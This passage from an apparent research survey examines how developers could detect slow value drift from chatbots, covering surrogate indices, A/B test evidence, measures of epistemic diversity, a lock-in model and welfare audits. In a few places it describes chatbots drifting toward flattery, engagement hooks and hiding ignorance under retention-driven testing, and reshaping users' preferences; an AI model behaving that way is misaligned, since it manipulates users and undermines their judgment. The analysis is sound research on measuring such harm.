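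An index can fail even when the surrogate captures every path. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how a hidden cause of both the surrogate and the outcome can mislead researchers. For example, people with supportive friends might be more satisfied with most things and also better at moral reasoning. If so, much of the 5-point coefficient reflects their friends' influence. Suppose raising satisfaction by one point improves the later score by only 1 point. The gain from the verdicts is then 0.4 points instead of 2, and a half-point harm by another path would outweigh it.

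#### Effects that keep growing

A slow value error creates another problem for surrogates because people keep using the chatbot after the short-run measurements end. Sigerson and colleagues point out that, for this reason, any permanent change to a product violates the usual surrogacy assumption.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose the surrogate is the moral-reasoning test, taken after one month. In the older records, scores at one month and at two years have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7, so the index multiplies any early difference by 0.7. If the verdicts lower scores by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the difference after one month is 0.01 and the predicted loss after two years is 0.007. The actual loss is 0.24, about 34 times the prediction. Researchers can learn from the older records how far differences between people persist, but not how an effect accumulates while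 its cause continues. For that, they need experiments that ran long enough for effects to grow.

### What companies have found

The largest published test of the method is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), in which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues analysed tests of 1,098 altered versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They predicted each version's average effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of the same measure. They then checked whether Netflix would have made the same decisions using the predictions as using the actual 63-day results, assuming that it launches a version when the result is positive and statistically significant.

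The two-month data favoured 79% of the versions that the predictions favoured (the precision). The predictions favoured 65% of the versions that the two-month data favoured (the recall). So for every 100 versions worth launching by the two-month standard, Netflix would have launched 65 after two weeks, along with about 17 others that did not meet it. It would not have launched any version that turned out to do significant harm to the measure.

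Zhang and colleagues also report that the statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The first 14 days are also part of the 63-day average, which makes agreement easier. The 95% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Since 86.5% of the predictions were not significant, compared with 79% of the two-month results, the two methods could have agreed on at most about 92.5% of versions.

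Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter tests are still worthwhile, because Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more tests. That reasoning doesn't apply to harm, because running more tests doesn't spare users the harms that were missed. The 65% applies to beneficial versions, but if predictions miss harmful ones as often, about a third would go undetected after two weeks.

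At the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, most specialists thought that early and late effects have the same sign. They suspected that published accounts exaggerate how often the sign reverses, because reversals are more interesting to write about. Researchers at Microsoft, for instance, could not find an experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. The specialists also thought it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the long-run measure itself.

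They named three kinds of change for which reversals are more common: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and some pricing experiments. When Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately showed people less relevant results, they at first put more effort into refining their searches but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. An early count of searches could have made the worse product look better.

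Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how often reversals happen. The experiments that last long enough to reveal them are also unrepresentative. Companies tend to stop a test early when a change is obviously bad, so they have more long-run data on helpful changes than on harmful ones.

For slow value errors, this evidence is only mildly reassuring. The ready verdicts are a change in content quality, one of the areas where reversals are more common. More importantly, these experiments mostly measure continued use and revenue. Even if early use reliably predicts later use, early approval may not predict what people would endorse on reflection, and *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Denton and colleagues note that designers of recommender systems made a similar change,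 moving from counting clicks to optimising "long-term value", but mostly defined that value as retention or sustained engagement.

### Whether coming back shows that people benefit

Defenders of retention can reply that it is some evidence of benefit. A person may click on a bad headline once, but she is less likely to return for a year to a product that keeps disappointing her. The Bing experiment supports this, as does Facebook's finding that sending fewer, more relevant notifications increased use after a year. People can also easily switch to a rival chatbot. And an outsider who sets retention aside has to say what would be better for users, which raises the problem of paternalism. Denton and colleagues accept that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures, and they don't propose replacing people's preferences with a single fixed idea of their welfare.

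Retention is stronger evidence that a chatbot benefits a user when the fault that harms other users also drives them away. Suppose a chatbot benefits half its users and harms the other half, and 70% of those it benefits are still using it after a year. If the fault irritates people, perhaps only 20% of those it harms will stay. A user who stayed then has a 78% chance of being someone the chatbot benefits, compared with 50% for users overall. But if the fault makes people less able to manage without the chatbot, perhaps 60% of those it harms will stay, and the chance is only 54%.

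Some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want the AI more while liking it less, which is some evidence that the second kind of fault exists. A company should therefore treat a fall in long-term retention as a warning, but not treat a rise as proof that its users are better off.

### How testing can select for retention

Critics of A/B testing worry that using retention as a surrogate also changes the chatbot. A company that tests many updates and releases only those that keep people coming back is selecting for whatever brings them back. That might be more accurate answers, but it might also be flattery, a habit of ending every answer with another suggestion, or a failure to admit ignorance when doing so might lead the user to try a rival.

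Each test is a weak form of selection, because it yields only a decision to release or reject an update. A simple model shows roughly how quickly many such decisions could add up. Suppose each proposed update randomly raises or lowers the chatbot's readiness to give verdicts, and this change has a correlation of 0.3 with the update's effect on retention. The company releases only updates that raise retention. Values in the upper half of a bell curve average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so a released update will increase readiness to give verdicts by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 standard deviations on average.

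After *n* releases, selection has moved the chatbot by 0.24*n*, while the random changes typically add up to about √*n*. The effect of selection therefore exceeds the random part after about 17 releases, or four months at one release a week. If the correlation is only 0.1, this takes about 160 releases, or three years. Noisy tests or rejecting updates for other reasons would slow the drift, but it can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

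When OpenAI tested its flattering April 2025 update, it tracked both how much people used the model and how they rated it. But companies rarely explain how much weight they give each measure, so outsiders can't tell how strongly they are selecting for heavy use or high ratings.

### How many long experiments a surrogate needs

Validating a surrogate requires at least some experiments that run long enough to observe the outcome it is supposed to predict. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". One such experiment can expose a bad surrogate, but it takes many more to show that a surrogate is reliable. If a surrogate predicts the right direction in 10 long experiments out of 10, it could still be wrong up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 correct predictions in a row, and lowering it to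 5% takes 59.

A drift of 0.01 standard deviations a month adds up to 0.24 after two years, and each of these experiments would need only 272 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. Running 29 of them would take about 16,000 people, plus replacements for those who drop out. The effect on the surrogate after a month would also have to be large enough to detect in groups of that size.

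A greater difficulty is that the 29 studies would have to test similar changes. The specialists at the workshop generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for the kind of experiment it came from, so one that works for notifications may mislead when a company changes its ranking of posts. A surrogate can also stop working once people try to improve it directly. One participant described a company that finds a link between use after 7 days and use after 60, and then sends people a notification every seventh day. Similarly, a chatbot could learn to ask "What do you think?" before each verdict, so that people mention more considerations, though they might not think any harder.

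Learning a surrogate index from experiments alone, without older records, requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components. Chance differences between groups can also distort the index. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic people, it will score higher both early and late, and the early score will seem to predict the late one even if the treatment did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment into two halves and taking the short-run effect from one half and the long-run effect from the other, so that the same chance difference can't influence both.

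*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for companies that have already completed many long experiments. It treats each past experiment as one data point, made up of the treatment's effect on each early day and on a much later day. To predict the later effect in a new experiment, it uses the past experiments whose early effects followed the most similar course. Because the method learns how effects change over time, it could in principle predict an effect that grows, provided that some effects in past experiments grew in a similar way.

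Hartog and colleagues tried this on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using days 6 to 19 to predict day 55. The assumptions behind the ordinary index did not hold in their data. Treatment effects changed over time differently from the outcomes themselves (p = 0.00002), and in about 77% of about 1,000 tests, the experiments most similar to the new one followed a significantly different pattern from the rest. The new method predicted more accurately than simpler ones that used the same data. The researchers could not compare it directly with the surrogate index, which needs records of individual users.

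AI developers don't appear to have a comparable collection of long experiments on their assistants. The randomised trials of chatbots by Fang, Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues lasted three or four weeks. Even the effect of a new model on engagement is hard to establish. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), a paper from Google, explains that marketing, media coverage and seasonal demand change at the same time as the model. Because a new version may improve much more at coding than at writing, the paper proposes estimating its effect by comparing people who use it for different tasks. It validates this approach on synthetic data.

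Athey and colleagues suggest building a shared "library" of surrogate indices that have correctly predicted long-run results in several studies. AI companies could contribute to such a library without revealing anyone's conversations, because the method that Hartog and colleagues propose needs only the average effects from each experiment.

A company with a validated index could have a warning two to three months after a change, with one month spent collecting the short-run measurements and one or two analysing them. Developing the index for outcomes two years away would take a little over two years, even if all 29 experiments began at once. By then the chatbots and the people using them would have changed, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that surrogates learned from older experiments can become outdated. The company would therefore have to start a few new long experiments every year to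 check that the index still worked.

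## Measuring the diversity of ideas and claims

Holdouts and surrogates mostly compare averages, which can improve even as a group's work becomes less varied. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but more alike. Measuring only the benefit to each writer would have missed the loss of variety.

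A loss of epistemic diversity, the range of distinct claims and ideas, may be an early sign of value drift. The argument for this comes from the philosophy of science. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reviews that work. Longino argued that a mixed community can correct distortions that a person working alone would struggle to detect. Zollman argued that a community that agrees too quickly may settle on the worse of two theories. If they are right, the range of views could shrink before the worst of the harm occurs. For example, if chatbots persuaded nearly everyone that relatives owe each other nothing, few people would still disagree, and they are the ones most likely to notice what had been lost. Researchers call the feared end point knowledge collapse, a state in which people reach human knowledge mainly through AI systems that present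 an ever narrower part of it.

This is a reason to monitor diversity, but nobody appears to have shown that a measured fall in it predicts later harm.

### Diversity in one model, across models and among people

Researchers use "diversity" for the range of answers one model gives, the differences between models, and the differences between people. Each can change without the others. Suppose a user asks three chatbots whether to lend her brother money. The first always advises against it, the second always advises lending, and the third always asks what she thinks she owes him. Each chatbot gives the same response every time, but together they offer three. If everyone moved to the first chatbot, the advice people receive would narrow although no model had changed. If people ignored the advice, their opinions would stay as varied as before.

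A fall in one of these quantities is therefore weak evidence that another has fallen. Most measurements so far have been of models, although the worry about slow value errors is about people.

### Counting claims

Simply counting distinct claims is too crude, because a claim that appears once in a thousand answers would count as much as one that appears in all of them. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, use Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists developed to measure the variety of species. If *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to type *i*, then

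*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy. Its exponential, *D*, is the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse. Suppose a chatbot gives four different reasons when people ask about lending to relatives. If each makes up a quarter of the reasons given, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, and *D* is 4. If one makes up 70% and the others 10% each, the entropy is 0.94 and *D* is about 2.6. All four reasons still appear, but a user is much more likely to get the same one twice. Entropy alone would be harder to interpret, because going from four equally common reasons to eight doubles *D* but raises the entropy by only half.

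To apply this to ordinary prose, Wright and colleagues follow four steps:

1. They put 200 differently worded requests about each topic to each model, such as a request for an essay on democracy.
2. A language model splits the responses into separate claims, three sentences at a time.
3. A program groups claims that mean the same thing, by testing whether each implies the other.
4. The researchers reduce the samples so that they cover the same share of each model's output.

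In an automated check, the groups averaged 4.17 out of 5 for quality, but the program missed an estimated 14% of the matches it should have made. Each missed match makes a model look slightly more diverse than it is.

The last step matters because samples of equal size are not equally complete. A thousand claims may include nearly everything a repetitive model produces about a topic, but miss many of the rarer claims of a varied one, so comparing them directly would understate the difference. Coverage is the estimated share of a model's output that belongs to groups already found. With *n* claims, of which *f*₁ groups contain one claim and *f*₂ groups contain two, it is

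*V* = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)

If 1,000 claims include 200 groups of one and 100 groups of two, coverage is about 80%. If another model's sample has 95% coverage, the researchers randomly discard claims from it until its coverage is also 80%, then compare the two values of *D*.

### Whether models are becoming narrower

The 2026 revision of the paper covers 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, and 155 topics, many of them historical events and public figures from 12 countries. The models' 1.7 million responses contained 70 million claims. Diversity generally rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen, and the largest generation-to-generation gains came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is evidence against the common view that models are stuck with narrow output or getting worse.

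All the models were less diverse than a web search. The first 40 Google results for a topic had an average diversity of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The real gap is probably larger than this 19%, because the search results had lower coverage. Giving models web passages to draw on raised their average diversity from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more, so diversity may fall as developers build bigger models. For topics from five of eight countries, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language Wikipedia.

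Web search is a poor long-term baseline, however, because the web is changing too. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, and that this share is growing by 8 percentage points a year. The most central sites are affected least. If search results came to resemble chatbots' answers, the gap would close even if the chatbots had not improved. A monitor could avoid this by keeping a fixed archive of pages from before 2023 as a second baseline.

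Kirsten and colleagues reported a bleaker result in September 2026. They tested ten models on requests with many good answers, such as writing about a well-known member of a profession. In ten attempts at the same request, the models named between 1.9 and 4 different people who fit it, on average. Together, the models named only 2% to 24% of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession. When asked repeatedly for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models kept returning Euclid's, although mathematicians know at least 200.

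The two findings are compatible. Wright and colleagues vary the wording of the request and count every claim in the response, while Kirsten and colleagues repeat a request and count only the person or proof the model chooses. A newer model could include more varied details in its essays about physicists and still write most of them about Einstein. For moral advice, what the model chooses to recommend probably matters more than how varied the supporting details are.

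Kirsten and colleagues also distinguish accessible diversity, which people see when they ask a question normally, from latent diversity, which appears when someone keeps asking for new answers. In the worst case, accessible diversity was only a hundredth of latent diversity. Asking for several answers at once recovered some of the difference. A chatbot that can list six considerations about a loan may therefore still give nearly everyone the same two. A monitor should measure the chatbot's default answers, since few people will ask for more.

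More variety isn't always better. When Qwen 2.5 was repeatedly asked for new names, 71% of the names it gave were invalid. Hill–Shannon diversity counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model that invented more facts could score higher. Kirsten and colleagues add that users often need a standard answer, and that a lack of variety matters more when people are learning or exploring, or when millions of them get the same answer.

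### Whether it helps to have many models

A society could tolerate chatbots that each express a narrow range of ideas if the chatbots differed enough from one another. Hodel and West (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. In each of ten rounds, the models generated text, the researchers pooled and shuffled it, and the models trained on the result. A single model did best at first because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Four models predicted real text best on average over the ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly and improved.

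The same Hill–Shannon formula gives an effective number of models. Hodel and West gave every model equal weight, so their effective number was the number of models. If four chatbots had 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of all use, the effective number would be 2.6, and even that would overstate the variety if the four gave similar answers. Their experiment used models of 125 to 350 million parameters, far smaller than commercial ones, and measured how well they predicted text. It supports the idea that variety slows decay when AI trains on AI output, but it had no human users, so it did not test whether people's ideas narrow.

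There is some evidence that commercial models push in the same direction. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 essays that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and asked three companies' models to revise them using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had changed the essays' meaning slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions changed it more, and all in much the same direction, even when the models were asked only to correct the grammar. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) found something similar for research ideas. Five language models generated 219,655 ideas, which were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas.

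### A model of lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that chatbots could narrow people's views by learning from people, repeating what they have learned back to them, and then learning from them again. Lock-in is the state in which a set of beliefs has become dominant and persistent.

Their mathematical model has *N* members, one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people, who all estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the share of loans between relatives that are repaid. At each step, every person makes an observation that is noisy but right on average, then tells the AI her updated belief and how confident she is in it. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result back. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of *λ*₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own, and 0.1 means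 treating it as one-tenth as precise as stated.

The trouble is double counting. A person takes the AI's estimate for independent evidence, although it already includes her own belief. She becomes more confident, reports this to the AI, and the AI passes the added confidence on to everyone. If every person's confidence rises by one unit, the AI's rises by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁, and its next report raises each person's by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. The threshold is therefore

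(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ = 1

Above the threshold, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate. Chance errors in the early observations then outweigh everything people observe later, and the group becomes certain of a false value. At or below the threshold, the group reaches the truth. With 100 people and one AI (*N* = 101), the group is at the threshold when both weights are 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If both weights are 0.2, the product is 4, and the recycled confidence quadruples on each round trip.

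For a billion users, weights of about 0.00003 would be enough for lock-in, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people's trust tends to shrink as the group gets larger. The result also depends heavily on how much weight the AI gives its users. If it treats their average belief as if it came from one person, *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is *λ*₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also omits fact-checking, conversations between people, and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

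The team also ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 users and the authority they consulted. On all four social and political questions, the users' opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. This shows that the mechanism can work in language as well as in equations, but it doesn't show that people would behave like the simulated users.

### The WildChat test

Qiu and colleagues then looked for narrowing in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models. The conversations came from 167,062 people who used the models through a third-party website over about a year in 2023 and 2024. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

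Hill–Shannon diversity would treat "mercy" and "forgiveness" as no more alike than "mercy" and "tax law". The team therefore arranged all 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch, and devised a measure called lineage diversity. Let |*T*| be the number of concepts in the tree, and |*T*ᵤᵥ| the number on the smallest branch that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts, *u* and *v*. Then

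*D* = 1 − ln(E[|*T*|/|*T*ᵤᵥ|]) / ln|*T*|

where E is the average over random pairs. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, if the smallest shared branch is always the whole tree, the ratio is 1 and *D* is 1. If it always contains 100 concepts, the ratio is 100 and *D* is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, *D* is 0.

Two predictions followed from the hypothesis. The diversity of people's messages should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward whenever a version trained on newer data replaces an old one. For value-laden concepts, the results on the main measure were mixed:

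| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend in messages to GPT-4 | Fell (p < .05) |
| Trend in messages to GPT-3.5 | Rose (p < .05) |
| Trend at each of three version changes | Turned downward (p < .05 each time) |
| Change within the same heavy users after version changes | Fell (p = .07) |

Diversity rose among GPT-3.5 users, which contradicts the first prediction, though it fell for both models when the researchers included all concepts. Two of the three breaks held up well on other measures of diversity. The third was significant on only two of six measures, and diversity moved the opposite way on one of the others. The test on individual users is the most useful for ruling out a change in who was using the site, but it included only 181 people for value-laden concepts. Diversity fell in all six versions of that test, though the fall was significant in only two.

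Even a clear bend in the trend would leave the cause uncertain. Gradual influences should not produce a sudden bend, so one on the date of a version change suggests that the new version mattered. But the new version could have mattered because it was better at certain tasks and attracted more requests for them, which would narrow people's messages without any feedback between their beliefs and the model's training. The measure also records what people write about, not which side they take. Two people who asked for opposite arguments about abortion would count as alike, so opinions could converge or split without changing the measure. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and call for randomised experiments.

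No replication on newer conversations appears to have been published. The WildChat data end in 2024, before chatbots reached most of their present users.

### Changes in people's writing, speech and research

Evidence about people themselves is strongest for style. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, either alone or with a chatbot available. Essays from people who relied heavily on the chatbot were neutral nearly 70% more often. However, the 27 heavy users chose how much to rely on it, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. The experiment also measured the positions taken in the essays, which may differ from what the writers believed afterwards.

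People can't paste a chatbot's words into conversation, so speech is a better guide than writing to what they have absorbed. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since revised) analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted talk in podcasts. For each word that ChatGPT favours, it estimated how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT, using other words whose frequency had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected between 13 and 18 months after the release. In a separate experiment, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". When they described new pictures alone a few minutes later, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and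 the other word 23% of the time.

"Delve" later fell to 15% below its expected level, after newer models had replaced the old ones and the word had become known as a sign of AI writing. "Meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common. Tracking only "delve" would have wrongly suggested that AI's influence on word choice had ended, so a list of marker words needs updating with each new model. A preference for one synonym over another also does not show that anyone's values have changed.

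The evidence on research topics conflicts. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, while research as a whole concentrates on fewer topics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) puts the narrowing at 4.63%, using data from 1980 to 2025. Most of that period predates chatbots, so the result mainly concerns AI as a research tool. The narrowing may simply reflect scientists using such tools where data are plentiful.

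*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for a change in topic diversity after 2022 in about 2.5 million papers, measuring how much the vocabulary of randomly chosen pairs of papers overlapped. Diversity was flat in mathematics and physics. In computer science it had been falling since well before ChatGPT, and the fall had slowed slightly. In biology and medicine it appeared to drop sharply after 2022, as the theory of homogenisation would predict, but removing 105 stock phrases eliminated most of the drop. These phrases came from standard passages about licences, authors' roles and data access, which journals had increasingly adopted.

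Without that check, the biomedical result would have been a convincing false alarm. Trends that began before the AI being monitored can also cause false alarms. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that it has become harder to identify an author's native language from scientific English, but that most of the change coincided with the spread of machine translation around 2016.

There is much less evidence on opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people discussed political controversies in small groups with messages suggested by AI. How much a person used the suggestions did not correlate significantly with changes in the diversity of opinion measured for that person. The study also found that AI assistance can reduce people's tendency to separate into like-minded groups, so a chatbot's effect may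 depend on what its designers ask it to do.

### How the indicator can mislead

People's views can converge because they have learned something. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, which predicts lock-in, everyone ends up agreeing whether the group locks into a false belief or finds the truth, so a fall in diversity can't distinguish the two. A better test would be to show randomly chosen people good evidence against the common view and measure how far they revise it. People who had learned the truth for good reasons should still respond to such evidence, whereas people in a locked-in group would hardly change their views. The test would also measure the ability to correct errors more directly than diversity does.

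Diversity can also stay the same while everyone moves in the same direction. Suppose four people rate how much they owe a brother in need, from 0 to 10:

- Before: 2, 4, 6, 8
- After: 1, 3, 5, 7

The Hill–Shannon diversity is 4 both times, and the spread is unchanged, but everyone now feels less obliged. The chatbot with the ready verdicts would produce this pattern if it moved all its users by the same amount. A monitor has to report the average alongside the diversity to detect this shift.

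Different measures can even disagree about the direction of a change:

- Before: 1, 1, 9, 9
- After: 4, 5, 6, 7

Hill–Shannon diversity doubles from 2 to 4 because there are now four distinct answers instead of two. But the standard deviation falls from 4 to 1.1 because the answers are much closer together. The change would reassure someone worried about losing nuance but not someone worried about losing dissent. Measures of diversity can also disagree on real data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that programmers' submissions became more alike in syntax after ChatGPT's release, with no comparable narrowing in their strategies. Analysts should therefore choose their measure before they see the results, and say which loss it is meant to detect.

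### How early a warning would come

Changes in a model's output are the quickest to measure. A company could collect and analyse 31,000 responses (200 on each of 155 topics) in perhaps one or two weeks, even before release. This is enough to find a large change. Wright and colleagues compared models with and without web passages and, using all their models, found an effect of 656 with a 95% confidence interval of ±34. A comparison of just two versions would have a standard error about √27, or 5.2, times larger. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 250, or 27% of the average diversity of 940. Comparing the versions topic by topic should improve on this.

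If each release narrowed the output by 3%, a company that compared every release with the same old version would need about ten releases to detect the change. At GPT-4o's pace of five updates a year, that would take two years. Using ten times as many topics would lower the smallest detectable change to 8.5%, and three releases would exceed that in about seven months.

Changes in people take longer to detect. Yakura and colleagues first published their results in September 2024, 22 months after ChatGPT's release, even though "delve" was an unusually conspicuous marker. Bekkerman and colleagues had three full years of papers from after the release, but research published in those years may have begun much earlier. For research topics, a delay of two to four years is realistic.

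A holdout would be the clearest way to measure changes in the diversity of people's opinions. With 27,600 survey answers per group, the number estimated earlier for a holdout of 5 million, researchers could detect a difference of about 1.7% in the spread of opinion (2.8/√*n*, if opinions follow a bell curve). If the chatbot narrowed the spread by 1% a year, the difference would take 20 months to become detectable. Monitors could therefore report a narrowing in chatbots' answers well before they could confirm one in people's views, but nobody has yet measured whether people's views narrow in response, or how long that takes.

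## Auditing whether users are better off

A welfare audit is meant to find out whether changes in users' opinions were good for them, which a company might not know even if it measured every change. For example, people who use the chatbot that gives ready verdicts may come to feel that they owe their relatives less. Some may have shed an unfair burden, while others may have lost something they valued.

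There is no standard procedure for one. Between them, though, the existing proposals supply six working parts:

- an account of what welfare consists of, which the auditor states before the audit begins
- instruments that measure it
- a sample of users, including people who have stopped using the product
- a comparison that separates the chatbot's effect from everything else that happened that year
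- an auditor who can see the company's records and has no stake in the result
- a rule for what the company must do if the result is bad

An audit without such a rule may find the same harm every year and change nothing.

### What the instruments measure

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. They recommend studying it with the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people how far they agree with five general statements about their lives, and the PERMA Profiler, which asks separately about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, start from a scale with six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They consider surveys too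 slow and costly for firms that are adopting AI quickly, so they would add records that firms and governments already keep. These records can be ambiguous because, as they point out, a rise in the use of support services may mean that people are struggling or that help has become easier to get.

General measures of well-being, such as life satisfaction, respond weakly to a specific harm. Suppose an AI's ready-made moral verdicts lower users' unaided moral reasoning by 0.01 standard deviations a month, and each standard deviation lost lowers life satisfaction by 0.1 standard deviations. Life satisfaction then falls by only 0.001 standard deviations a month. With 5,000 people per group, the decline in reasoning becomes detectable after 5.6 months and the decline in life satisfaction after 56 months.

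Follow-up questions are more specific. Anderson and colleagues propose asking willing users, days or weeks after a conversation, about regret, clarity or progress towards their goals. A month after the woman asked about her brother's loan, the chatbot's developer could ask whether she would make the same choice again and whether she could explain it to him. If 10% of users normally regret such choices, detecting a rise to 12% requires about 3,800 answers per group. At the response rate in the Facebook advertising study (0.55%), the developer would have to invite about 700,000 people per group, and those who answer may be people with strong feelings.

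The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests watching for users who regret their time on a platform or report losing self-control. It is about recommender systems, but the same questions suit chatbots. It also recommends external surveys, which would provide a check on the platform's own claims. Regret is a good sign that people overuse and resent a product, but it is less useful for detecting harm from a chatbot's ready verdicts, because users who enjoy them and don't notice they are losing practice at judging for themselves have nothing to regret.

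Benchmarks score a model's answers instead of asking people questions. Ruan and colleagues describe the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which rates answers on seven dimensions, including relationships, meaning, character and faith. In its first test of 28 models, the weak points included faith, character and meaning. It combines the seven scores using a geometric mean so that strength in one dimension doesn't hide weakness in another, but the effect can be small. A model that scores 90 on six dimensions and 30 on the seventh has a geometric mean of 77, compared with an ordinary average of 81.

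A benchmark that scores single answers cannot show an effect on a person, because no person takes part. It doesn't measure what a user would have done without the answer, whether she followed it, or how many similar answers she had already received. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but after weeks of such replies she may have put off looking honestly at her situation. They recommend testing longer conversations and repeating the tests after every major update. Those tests would reveal more about the model, but they still wouldn't measure what happened to the user.

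| Instrument | What it measures | Earliest result | What it would miss about the ready verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-satisfaction and flourishing scales | How people judge their lives, overall or by domain | Months to years | A small loss in one ability |
| Follow-up questions | What came of a particular decision | Days to weeks | Lost practice, spread over many decisions |
| Surveys of regret and self-control | Whether people wish they had used the product differently | Weeks | Any harm that users have come to approve of |
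| Benchmarks of model answers | The quality of the answers | Days, even before release | Any effect on a person |

### When people's standards change

All methods that rely on asking users share a weakness that matters especially for value drift. Lange (2026) warns in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that if a developer optimises a chatbot for engagement, long use can shift people's preferences towards whatever the chatbot can easily satisfy. An audit would then count their later satisfaction as a success, even though it resulted from the chatbot changing what they wanted.

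Part of this problem is response shift, in which a person's standard of judgement changes between surveys. Researchers who study psychological measurement know it best from medicine, where people with a chronic illness sometimes rate their quality of life as highly as they did before they fell ill. Some have recalibrated the scale, so they now give a 7 to a day they once would have called a 5. Others have changed their priorities or their idea of what a good life is.

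The usual check is the then-test. At the end of a study, researchers ask people to rate how they are now and then to re-rate how they were at the start, using their current standard.

Suppose the woman rates how carefully she treats her family, from 0 to 10. She gives herself a 5 if she weighs as many considerations as she thinks a decent person should, then adds a point for each extra one or subtracts a point for each one she misses.

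| | Considerations she weighs | Number she thinks she should weigh | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the chatbot | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| After a year | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Then-test: her earlier self, by today's standard | 6 | 1 | 10 |

The user still rates herself 7, although she now weighs half as many considerations. In the then-test, she rates her earlier self again by her current standard and gives a 10. Her present 7 is three points below that, so by her current standard she has declined. She originally rated her earlier self 7, and the difference between that rating and the 10 shows how far her standard has dropped.

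This works only if she remembers accurately. If she believes she weighed four considerations a year ago, she will give her earlier self a score of 8, and the measured loss shrinks from three points to one. People who assume they have improved may remember their past as worse than it was.

The then-test has a deeper problem when people's values have changed. Suppose the woman has come to see long deliberation about relatives as a waste of time. Asked to re-rate her earlier self, she might answer 4 because she used to agonise so much. The then-test would show an improvement of three points. It applies today's standard to both dates to correct for changes in how people use a scale, but when values have drifted, the auditor needs to question today's standard.

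### Standards that don't move with the user

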